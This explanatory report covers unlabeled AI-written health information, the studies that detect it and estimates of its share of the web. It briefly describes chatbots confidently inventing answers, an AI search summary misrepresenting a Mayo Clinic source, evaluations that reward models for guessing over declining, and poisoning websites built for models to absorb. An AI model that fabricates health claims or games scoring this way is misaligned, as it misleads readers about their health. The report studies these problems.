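# Unlabeled AI-Written Health Information and the Misinformation It Spreads

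## What unlabeled machine-written health text is and how it reaches readers

Unlabeled machine-written health text is health information that a language model wrote and someone published without telling readers. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one word after another; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, publishers have used these programs to write web articles about symptoms, diets and drugs, as well as books and parts of research papers. Some of that text is wrong, and the errors read as smoothly as the accurate parts.

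### Machine text, AI-assisted text and the AI label

*Machine text* is text that a language model wrote entirely or mostly. *AI-assisted text* is text that a person drafted and then had a language model substantially edit or extend; a spelling check does not count. An *AI label* is a statement, visible to the reader, that AI wrote or edited the text. A tag that only software can read is not a label.

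The definitions are hard to apply. In February 2023 the American magazine *Men's Journal* ran an article called "What All Men Should Know About Low Testosterone". It carried the byline "Men's Fitness Editors" and a notice at the top that the editorial team had reviewed and fact-checked it. The technology news site Futurism showed the article to Bradley Anawalt, chief of medicine at the University of Washington Medical Center, who found 18 errors, including the equation of low blood testosterone with hypogonadism, a broader medical term. The magazine's owner, the Arena Group, then rewrote the article almost completely but denied that a machine was to blame. Arena called the faulty content "the product of journalists", saying that the software had only retrieved and combined older pieces from the *Men's Fitness* archive and that a journalist had edited the result.

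If Arena was right, journalists had made the medical claims years earlier, software had selected and merged them, and an editor had approved the result. The article is then machine text if we classify it by who assembled it, but closer to AI-assisted text if we go by where the claims came from. Only someone with the old articles and every intermediate draft could tell how much of the wording came from the model, and readers never have those.

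Researchers who measure such text mostly don't separate AI-generated from AI-assisted writing. The detection software that Pew Research Center used on web pages scores each text from 0 to 1, where 0 means fully human, so assisted writing can fall anywhere in between. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, count the two kinds together. So do Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, who found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on one in ten of 10,000 sampled pages. Combining them is reasonable given cases like the testosterone article, but it means a single percentage can cover both a chatbot draft that nobody read and a nurse's own essay that a model heavily reworked.

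### Authorship, disclosure and truth

People arguing about this kind of text often conflate three questions whose answers vary independently: whether a machine wrote it, whether the publisher told the reader, and whether it is true.

In 2024, the Australian science magazine *Cosmos* published six articles produced with OpenAI's GPT-4 and disclosed that it had done so. Jackson Ryan, president of the Science Journalists Association of Australia, found descriptions of scientific processes in them that were wrong or vastly simplified, according to Dawn's *Australian science magazine slammed over AI-generated articles*. One article put the onset of rigor mortis at three to four hours after death, although research shows no such definite timing. The articles contained these errors even though readers had been told about the use of AI. Unlabeled machine-written articles can also be accurate, and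 this is probably common. For example, one that sets out the standard vaccination schedule correctly misleads readers only about who wrote it.

It can be easier to show that a text is false than to show that AI wrote it. In May 2025, the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health cited papers that did not exist. Readers could confirm this by searching for the papers, but they could only infer whether a language model had invented them, because the report included no statement about AI. PolitiFact, a fact-checking outlet, quoted an expert who complained that without disclosure or verification, readers cannot know whether such information is based on real evidence. The best argument for a label is that it may help readers decide how carefully to check a text, though it may also lower their trust in a text that is accurate.

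Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, defines misinformation as health claims that are inaccurate, misleading or unsupported by evidence, whatever the writer's intent. Disinformation is deliberate misinformation. AHRQ PSNet's *Quality and safety of artificial intelligence generated health information*, a notice on a US government patient-safety site, also separates AI errors from malicious disinformation.

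A language model has no motive, so whether its text is meant to deceive depends on whoever runs it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey*, name two groups with reasons to deceive: sellers of unproven remedies, and states that want to weaken another country's health. Many other publishers do not care whether their pages are accurate, and post drafts they have not read because each page earns a little advertising money. Their false claims are misinformation rather than disinformation, because they may not intend to mislead readers about health.

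The misinformation can also be subtler than an outright false claim. The forms Nan lists include incomplete explanations, invented details and real evidence taken out of context. Anawalt said the testosterone article stayed close enough to the published science to have "the ring of truth", although much of it was false or misleading.

### From publisher to reader

A person or company prompts a model and publishes the output on a website, in a newspaper or magazine, through an online bookshop or in a scientific journal. These outlets differ mainly in who checks the text before the public sees it. A website may have no one to check it. Newspapers and magazines have editors, but editors can miss errors, as they did at *Men's Journal*. An online bookshop can sell a self-published guide to diabetes that no clinician has read, and a journal's peer reviewers may judge a paper's argument without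 looking up each of its references.

All of these checks become weaker as the volume of text grows. DeVerna and colleagues point out that a public health agency used to vet a small set of advisories before release, but could not feasibly vet millions of variants for different audiences and languages. A slight error or an outdated recommendation can then reach many people before any editor or clinician sees it. But they also stress that the low cost of producing text lets an agency write for people whose language it previously ignored.

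Search engines then influence which pages readers see. They rank pages by relevance and signs of quality but cannot directly test each medical claim, so a well-written page with false information can rank above an accurate page that is poorly written. Google says it puts extra weight on reliability for health topics.

AI search tools, such as Perplexity, ChatGPT with search, or the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results, use web pages to write an answer and cite those pages. This extra step can introduce false claims even when the source is accurate. A researcher who co-wrote the DeVerna paper searched for a suitable diet after an emergency-room diagnosis of gallstones. The AI summary described a diet that would supposedly get rid of the stones and cited the Mayo Clinic, whose article had in fact debunked that remedy as ineffective and risky.

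A tool can also faithfully repeat a page that was false to begin with. In both cases the reader loses most of what would have helped them judge the claim. Alon and Levkovich (2026), in *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools*, observe that people now get a single coherent answer instead of a set of sources to compare, and that the origin of a claim becomes harder to see unless the tool makes its sources easy to inspect. An AI label on the original page can also be lost, because the tool rewrites the text and passes on at most a link.

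Some readers come across this text without looking for health information. DeVerna and colleagues distinguish information seeking from what they call idle exposure, in which people see health claims during ordinary browsing. Their example is Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, whose public replies about vaccine safety also reach people who didn't ask for them. Readers are also poorly placed to catch errors missed at earlier steps. In Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, half of US adults said they find it at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information is accurate.

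A false page may also shape later AI answers and articles, because developers train new models on web text and search tools draw on it daily. Some people exploit this by creating websites full of false claims for models to absorb, a practice known as poisoning.

### Where people look for health information

Far more people still use search engines than AI chatbots for health information. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organization, asked 1,343 adults in February and March where they had sought health information or advice in the past year. Eighty percent had asked a health professional, 68% had used a search engine and 32% had used an AI chatbot. YouGov also found that people most often turn first to search engines and health professionals. Outlets that publish articles are also common sources. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 60% of adults got health information at least sometimes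 from major health websites such as WebMD, and 46% from news organizations.

The search figure includes a good deal of AI use, because many search engines now put a machine-written summary above the links. The most detailed numbers are older, from an April 2025 survey of 1,653 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. In that survey, 79% said they were likely to look online for an answer about a symptom or condition. Of those who search online for health information, 65% had seen AI-generated answers at the top of their results. The share was 75% among people aged 35 to 49 and 49% among those 65 and over. Most went on to follow links, with 65% saying they always or often did, 24% sometimes, and 8% rarely or never. People reported these habits themselves and may have described them too favorably.

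Several recent surveys cover deliberate use of chatbots, and their results differ mostly because their questions differ. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports a Gallup survey. KFF (2026) polled people about monthly use, and Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, asked whether people ever use chatbots for any of eight health reasons.

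| Survey | Fielded | Use of AI tools or chatbots for health | Share of US adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | October 2025 | At least sometimes | 22% |
| Gallup, in HealthDay | October–December 2025 | Any reported use | 25% |
| KFF | February–March 2026 | In the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | At least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | Ever, for at least one of eight reasons | 34% |

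The clearest sign of growth is KFF's monthly figure, 17% in June 2024. Kikuchi and colleagues found that a quarter of adults use chatbots to look for the cause of their symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over.

None of these surveys can count the readers of unlabeled machine text, because people can report only the AI use they know about, such as opening a chatbot or noticing an AI summary. Someone who read an article on kidney stones last week cannot report that a language model wrote it if nobody told them.

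### Why language models write fluent falsehoods

The usual word for a confident false statement from a language model is *hallucination*. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know.

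The first cause is how developers train the models. A model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It learns grammar and spelling almost perfectly because their patterns recur throughout that text. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so if it appears only once or never, the model has little basis for predicting it but can still produce a date in the correct format. Kalai and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, the rate of false statements about such facts is at least roughly the fraction of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the text.

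Their proof turns writing into sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors, and sort it with the model's own probabilities: any statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability counts as valid. The theorem then reads:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. This ratio is small for facts such as birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and ordinary training tends to keep it small. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones, even if its training text contains no errors. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* notes that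 real training text does contain errors, along with outdated advice, and that it stops at a cutoff date.

Later stages of training reduce these errors, but the second cause is that the tests used to compare models reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know." A model that is 30% likely to be right gains, on average, 0.3 points by guessing and nothing by declining. Kalai and colleagues cite a test of factual questions on which OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) blames the same incentives. A model writing an article has even less room to decline, since a publisher who orders 1,000 words on a supplement expects the full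 length.

In medicine, this reasoning suggests that errors should be most common in details that rarely appear in the training text. The fact that smoking causes lung cancer appears there many times, but the dose in one small trial, or one paper's title and author list, may appear only once. These details make a health article look well researched, and the prose around them is equally polished whether they are right or wrong.

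Newer models do better, which Nan credits to safety training and to having models consult sources before they answer. Nan also warns that studies of older models may overstate how often current ones fail in some ways. These measures lower the risk but don't remove it, since a model that consults sources can still use an outdated one. Articles that publishers generated in 2023 and never revised also still contain any errors the models made at the time.

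## How detectors estimate the share of machine-written text

Publishers rarely say when a model wrote a page, so researchers infer the amount of machine text using a *detector*, software that estimates from the wording alone whether a model wrote a text. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of machine texts that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of human texts that it leaves unflagged. Researchers want to know the *prevalence*, the true share of machine text in a collection, but the share that the detector flags can be well above or below it.

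### Scoring how predictable the wording is

Because language models work by predicting the next word, researchers can run one over an existing text and read off how probable each word was. Machine text consists mostly of words that models rate as likely, while people choose unlikely words more often. The usual measure of this is *perplexity*, which is high when the wording is hard to predict. In its logarithmic form it is an average over the text's L tokens (words or pieces of words):

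log-perplexity = −(1/L) × sum of log(probability of each token)

Perplexity alone fails when the prompt is unusual. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) gives the example of asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Writers rarely mention capybaras and astrophysics together, so the output had a higher perplexity than typical human writing, and a detector without access to the prompt would have classified it as human-written.

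Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second, closely related model. It divides the log-perplexity by the *cross-perplexity*, which measures how surprising one model's predictions for the text are to the other. A strange topic raises both numbers, so the ratio depends much less on the topic. Binoculars flags text that scores below about 0.9 as machine-written, and the capybara text scored 0.73. The method needs no training on examples of machine text. In 2024 it caught over 90% of ChatGPT's samples in several collections while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of human texts.

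### Learning from labeled examples

Pangram is a commercial detector. Its developers built it as a classifier by further training a language model on texts they knew were written by humans or machines, so that it learned whatever patterns of wording separate the two. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram divides a text into segments, gives each a probability of being AI-written, and then produces an overall score and a label such as human, mixed or AI.

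Two good classifiers can produce different estimates of the share of AI-written text. The newspaper study ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 that it had labeled human. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 88.2% of them. Nearly all the disagreements were over articles that Pangram had labeled AI, 108 of which GPTZero labeled human.

Pangram's developers also publish a smaller free model, Open Pangram, which Pew Research Center used for its web survey. Bestvater and colleagues counted a page as machine-written if it scored at least 0.2 out of 1, a cutoff they chose to bring the results close to those of the commercial version. The two versions agreed on 96% of 62,370 pages, but most pages are human-written, and two detectors will agree on most of those anyway. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was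 0.61.

### Counting words across a whole collection

Researchers can also estimate the share without judging any single text. Language models overuse certain words, so those words become more common in a collection as more of its authors use models. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human-written abstracts and 5% of machine-written ones (invented numbers). If it now appears in 2% of all abstracts, a quarter of the way from 1% to 5%, then about a quarter of the abstracts are machine-written.

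Real studies combine shifts in the use of many words. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, credit Weixin Liang and colleagues with using such shifts to estimate the share of scientific abstracts that models had modified. The method doesn't classify individual abstracts, so it can't lead to a false accusation against an author, but it also can't show which abstracts to check. It suits medical abstracts better than the web as a whole, since it needs many texts of the same type and a comparable set from before ChatGPT. It also overestimates the share if people start using the models' most characteristic words in their own writing.

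### From the flagged share to the prevalence

A detector that is rarely wrong about human text can still produce many false flags if machine text is rare. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) illustrates this with *machine-dominated sites*, websites whose informational prose is mostly machine text. Suppose 5% of 10,000 sites are machine-dominated and a detector catches all 500. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,500 sites, it adds 95 false flags, so about one in six of its 595 flags is wrong. If only 1% of the sites were machine-dominated, about half the flags would be wrong.

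Missed machine text pushes the flagged share the other way. Both errors appear in one equation:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving it for the prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 18% of pages, the share of machine-written pages is (0.18 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.69 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.68, or 25%. As a check, the detector would flag about 172 of 250 machine-written pages and about 8 of 750 human-written pages, which is 180 of 1,000, or 18%. The word count above uses the same calculation, with a single word as a very weak detector.

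The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the sensitivity in this example were 0.5, the prevalence would be 35% rather than 25%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, the detector is hardly better than chance, and the formula divides by a number close to zero. Many studies skip the correction. Bestvater and colleagues, for example, reported the uncorrected flagged share, although Open Pangram had flagged around 1% of pages collected before ChatGPT existed.

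### Judging whole websites

He and Govindan reduced the errors themselves by judging sites instead of pages. If one source writes most of a site, a detector's correct verdicts on its pages should eventually outnumber the mistakes. Their system, DeGenTWeb, works as follows:

1. It extracts the main text of each page and leaves out menus and footers.
2. It drops pages that are not in English, have fewer than 200 tokens, do not look like continuous prose, or share more than half their content with other pages on the site.
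3. It scores 15 of the remaining pages with Binoculars. A site with fewer than 15 gets no verdict.
4. It reduces the scores to nine numbers, their 10th, 20th and so on up to 90th percentiles.
5. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and labels the site according to which side of a cutoff the total falls on.

The researchers needed sites of known authorship to train and test the classifier. They took human text from 10,000 sites that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, saved in 2014. They made machine-dominated versions of 1,172 such sites by having a language model briefly describe each page and then write a new page from the description alone.

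DeGenTWeb wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human sites and missed 1.5% of the machine-dominated ones. These figures are cautious, because the error rates were no higher in nine out of ten random splits of the data. At these rates, if 5% of sites were machine-dominated, about one flag in 44 would be false. With one page per site instead of 15, DeGenTWeb missed 15.2% of machine-dominated sites. The page filters mattered about as much. When the researchers removed only the non-English pages, it missed 13.7% of machine-dominated sites and wrongly flagged 1.7% of human ones. It also remained accurate on sites unlike its training data, which the researchers made in 2025 with two commercial website builders. It missed 2.2% of those made with Wix and 2.6% of those made with B12.

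DeGenTWeb achieves this accuracy by classifying only sites with 15 suitable pages, which 117,069 of the roughly 1.3 million sites sampled from Common Crawl had. A clinic site with six short pages about its services would not be classified. DeGenTWeb also leaves out nearly all AI-assisted text. It flagged at most three of 328 sites whose human text a model had polished. Its estimates therefore cannot be compared with those from studies that count machine text and AI-assisted text together.

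### Text from the models of 2026

In September 2026 Wix overhauled its website builder. DeGenTWeb detected none of the 67 sites that He and Govindan generated with the new version. The median page on these sites scored 0.97 on Binoculars, in the human range, compared with 0.86 for the older Wix sites. DeGenTWeb also missed every site they made with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, but it still caught most of those made with some other recent models, such as DeepSeek V3.2.

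Pangram was far more accurate than Binoculars. When it replaced Binoculars inside DeGenTWeb, the system identified every new Wix site. The researchers also tested Pangram on 660 Wix blog posts and 660 human-written pages from 2014, and it classified all 1,320 correctly. Even with the best cutoff, Binoculars would have classified at most 62.5% of the same pages correctly. The test was small, and zero errors on 660 human-written pages is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%. Classifying 100,000 sites cost about $300 with Binoculars and would cost over $100,000 with Pangram, so He and Govindan kept Binoculars for their main survey and treat its results as a lower bound.

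Classifiers can also miss text from models released after they were trained. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions released between June 2023 and August 2026 rewrite 4,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT. They trained classifiers on rewrites by each vendor's earlier versions and tested them on rewrites by the next version, with the cutoff set to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, the classifier caught at least 85% of the rewrites, but it caught only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The vocabulary of these two versions differed most from that of their closest predecessors. Such a change would also skew a word-frequency estimate that relied on words typical of an older model.

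Retraining detectors helps only partly. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 classifiers side by side, one for each version. Together, the classifiers caught nearly all the machine-written text but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only about 1%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged one human abstract in 5,000 and missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. It scored perfectly on the Wix posts, but rewritten abstracts are harder to detect because they are short and keep the human author's content, and Muse-Glimmer was an unusually hard case. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), the later Pangram 4.1 flagged 96.7% of fully machine-written documents and no human-written ones.

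### Treating the error rates as unknown

If sensitivity changes with every generation of models, a correction that uses one fixed value will eventually be wrong. Visokay and colleagues estimate the error rates and the prevalence together with a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown and gives more weight to the combinations that best fit the observed flags. For a single detector, the model uses the same equation as the Rogan-Gladen correction but produces a range instead of one number.

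The study used 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars also scored those with English text. The researchers measured false flags on the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models. They had set Open Pangram's cutoff so that it flagged 1% of human text in standard test collections. On the pre-2022 web pages, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. To rule out early machine text as the explanation, they ran the commercial Pangram 4 on a random sample of 20,100 pre-2022 pages, and it flagged two.

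Old snapshots contain no known machine text, so the researchers had to measure sensitivity on the test collections. They excluded one collection because Open Pangram had been trained on part of it. Including it would have raised the detector's measured sensitivity for fully machine-written English text from 0.725 to 0.899, making the estimated prevalence about a fifth too low. For other languages, the sensitivity was only 0.363.

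Visokay and colleagues' estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram because Binoculars contributed little. Their statistical model estimated that Binoculars performed close to chance on single web pages, and in the latest snapshots Binoculars flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. DeGenTWeb got much better results from Binoculars by filtering pages strictly and pooling 15 per site, although its method also failed on text from the newest language models.

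The hardest problem is determining how the detector's error rates changed after 2022. If a detector flags more pages each year, machine text may be spreading, or the detector may be making more mistakes on human pages, and the flags alone are not enough to distinguish the two. Visokay and colleagues assume that each error rate shifted once and then stayed constant. Of the 17 versions of their model, 15 allowed both this shift and a change in prevalence over time, and their estimates of the share of machine text in August 2026 ranged from 22.3% to 24.2%. Without the shift, the estimate was 27.7%, but the model fit the data much worse. In a small pilot that let specificity drift gradually, estimates ranged from 9% to 22%. The growth of machine text is therefore much more certain than its exact level, and the published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% understates the uncertainty about that level.

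### Texts that detectors misjudge

Short texts give a detector less evidence. He and Govindan cite a test in which Binoculars missed 4% of machine texts of 256 tokens and 20% of those of 128 tokens. Binoculars also wrongly flags short pages more often. Among the English pages from before 2022, it wrongly flagged 6.9% of those with 500 to 900 characters and 1.3% of those with 1,800 or more. Open Pangram showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging 3.7% of the short pages and 5.9% of the long ones.

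Mixed authorship causes larger disagreements. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, took the introductions of 30 articles on healthcare simulation from before ChatGPT and had GPT-4o edit or rewrite them to different degrees. Three free detectors then estimated what percentage of each text was AI-written. The averages were:

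| How the introduction came about | ZeroGPT | Phrasly | Grammarly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human only | 6.5 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| Human, light AI editing | 20.2 | 24.8 | 3.0 |
| Human, heavy AI editing | 43.1 | 45.1 | 11.5 |
| AI, from the human author's points | 89.9 | 85.6 | 62.5 |
| AI, from the title alone | 92.5 | 92.4 | 50.0 |

Two of these tools rate a heavily edited introduction as almost half machine-written, while the third rates it as mostly human. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but after a model had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on whether a study means to count AI-assisted text. Including such text also leads to more false flags. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*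 (2026) found very few false flags on essays from before ChatGPT when only the label "AI" counted, but many more for Pangram when "mixed" counted too.

People writing in a second language often use common words and simple constructions, which makes their text more predictable. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48–76% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. Binoculars did not show this bias on a different set of learners' essays, correctly classifying 99.67% of them both before and after grammar correction. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations outside the detector's scope. The detector may therefore give an unreliable score to a leaflet that a doctor wrote in Portuguese and published in machine translation.

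Binoculars is probably less reliable on formulaic medical prose, because language models have memorized text that recurs across the web and can predict it easily. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars classed three of 11 famous texts as machine-written, and the US Constitution scored 0.76. DeGenTWeb wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible, and a shopping site because of its repeated disclaimers. Drug leaflets and standard warnings repeat in much the same way. Classifiers may do better, since abstracts also contain many stock phrases and Pangram wrongly flagged only one of the 5,000 human-written abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's sample.

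Neither He and Govindan nor Visokay and colleagues measured error rates separately for health pages, so correcting a health-specific share means using rates from general web text, which can change the estimate substantially. In the worked example above, if the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-written health pages instead of 1%, and still flagged 18% of pages overall, the estimated prevalence would be 20% rather than 25%.

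## How much health information is machine-written

Nobody appears to have measured what share of online health information is written by language models. The closest evidence is a few estimates for the whole web, one study of herbal remedy books and some counts from social platforms. The web-wide estimates range from 7% to about 50%, mainly because researchers counted different things. Researchers still disagree about how much machine-written text English-language pages contain.

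### The web-wide estimates

Two teams measured AI writing across everything Common Crawl had saved in a given month, including pages people wrote long before ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues covered all languages, corrected for detector error and estimated the share at about 24% for August 2026.

Other researchers studied new material. Dolezal and colleagues used the earliest copy of each page saved by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages. They tested only the page's longest paragraph, provided it had at least 100 words, and classified about 35% of new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles and list-style posts, and estimates that half of those published in early 2026 were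 machine-written. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* describes Graphite as a digital marketing agency. He and Govindan found that machine-dominated sites made up 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl first archived in the first half of 2026.

| Study | Unit counted | All or new | Language | Detector | AI-assisted text counts? | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages, July 2026 | All | English | Open Pangram | Yes | 10% |
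| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | New | English | Open Pangram | Yes | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages, August 2026 | All | Any | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English | Yes | About 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Pages, first half of 2025 | New | English | Pangram 3 | Yes | About 35% |
| Graphite | Articles, early 2026 | New | English | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | Yes, if it makes up most of the article | About 50% |
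| He and Govindan | Sites first archived in early 2026 | New | English | Binoculars | No | 20.9% |
| He and Govindan | Sites archived 2020–2026 | All | English | Binoculars | No | 7.3% |

### Why the estimates differ

Old pages stay online, so machine text makes up a much smaller share of all pages than of new ones. Pew's two figures illustrate this. Suppose Open Pangram flags 35% of the pages published since ChatGPT's release and 1% of older pages. If 26% of the pages in a snapshot are recent, it will flag about 10% overall, which is what Pew found. The 26% is inferred, because Bestvater and colleagues found a publication date in the code of just 10–15% of pages. The 35% may not hold for recent pages in general, because blog posts and news stories usually carry a date, while a clinic's list of services usually doesn't.

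Dolezal and colleagues also found 35%, but the match is partly coincidence. They measured pages that were new in the first half of 2025, while Pew's figure is an average over everything dated from the end of 2022 to July 2026, including months when few people had started to publish machine-written text.

Graphite's figure is higher, probably because it covers only articles and leaves out contact pages, product listings and forum threads. It also leaves out articles without *schema markup*, code that tells search engines a page is an article. Publishers often add this code to do well in search, so the sample probably leans toward sites that produce articles to attract traffic. Wrongly flagged human writing explains little of the difference, since the three detectors flagged only 1.4–1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT. Mixed authorship also explains little of it. Graphite counts an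 article as machine-written if GPTZero labels it "mixed", but GPTZero gave only 6.4% of articles that label.

The sources also report different trends. Graphite's share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and it has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then. These findings can both be true because the share of all pages can rise while the share of new articles stays flat. For example, if models write half of new pages and only a quarter of existing ones, adding the new pages raises the overall share.

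This doesn't explain why the increase sped up. People may be publishing more pages overall, or using models more for pages that aren't articles, such as service descriptions. Open Pangram may also be wrongly flagging human-written pages more often than it used to, which Visokay and colleagues could only partly rule out.

He and Govindan's figures for new sites rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 25.0% in early 2025, then fell to 20.9%. The drop may not be real, because the detector Binoculars misses text from several of the newest models and the last figure is based on only 2,839 sites. All these percentages are lower bounds.

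None of this explains the gap between the two estimates for English pages. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% for pages entirely in English, more than three times Pew's 10%, even though both teams ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl snapshots taken about a month apart. Correcting Pew's figure with Visokay and colleagues' sensitivity of 0.725 and a specificity of 0.99 raises it only to about 13%.

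Differences between the samples may explain some of the rest. Visokay and colleagues required at least 500 characters of main text, which excluded 42% of the archive's captures. Pew did not report a minimum length. But even if 42% of Pew's sample were pages that short and the detector flagged none of them, the share among the remaining pages would be about 17%, or 23% after correction.

The commercial version of Pangram could help settle the question. Bestvater and colleagues compared the two versions and found that they gave reasonably close overall shares. Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial version only on web pages from before 2022, so their higher estimate for 2026 has not been checked against it. For now, the share of English-language pages with substantial AI writing or editing could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

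### Official, commercial and little-known sites

The two teams agree much better about where machine text is most common:

| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues, early 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Pew's .gov figure is about five flagged pages out of 669. Open Pangram flagged 0.2–0.6% of .gov and .edu pages from before ChatGPT's release, so a real rise on government sites is hard to distinguish from detector error in Pew's data. Visokay and colleagues, however, found a rise on both domains, from a little over 2% in early 2024 to about 6%.

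Differences in language and page length don't fully explain the gap between commercial and government pages. After adjusting every domain to the same mix of languages, page lengths and link positions, Visokay and colleagues estimated that 26.4% of .com pages and 7.5% of .gov pages were machine-written. The adjusted .gov figure is less certain because government sites have few or no pages of many common types, so the statistical model had to extrapolate.

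Machine text is also more common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number of links a domain receives and the importance of the linking domains. The top tier has about 900 domains, including Wikimedia, Harvard and the European Union, and 11.6% of its pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The figure was 27.5% in the bottom tier, which is mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. The two lowest tiers together hold 70.5% of pages and account for almost four fifths of the growth in machine text since the end of 2021.

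People look for health information on both official and commercial sites. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes on .gov and the Mayo Clinic on .org, while WebMD and many clinics and supplement sellers use .com. Suppose someone reads 20 pages about a new diagnosis, with 12 on .com sites, four on .org and four on .gov. If health pages involve AI as often as other pages on the same domains, about four of the 20 would involve AI by Visokay and colleagues' estimates and about one by Pew's. If the person read only .gov pages, about one in 17 would involve AI, even by the higher estimate.

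The share of machine text that people read also differs from the share that exists. PageRank can be interpreted as the share of time a person clicking links at random would spend on each domain. That person would spend about 30% of the time in the top tier, which holds only 4% of pages, and so would see less machine text than the 24% average suggests. But a search for a rare condition or an obscure supplement may lead to sites that few others link to.

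A site that predates ChatGPT may still publish machine-written pages. A study by He and Govindan compared older and newer pages on 34,172 sites that had some from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14.0% of the sites, the wording had become clearly more machine-like, meaning that three quarters of the newer pages scored below a level that three quarters of the older pages exceeded. Randomly shuffling the dates produced such a change on only about 1% of sites. One of the sites that changed had kept the same author name and topics, though its later posts were shorter and more formulaic.

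### Herbal remedy books on Amazon

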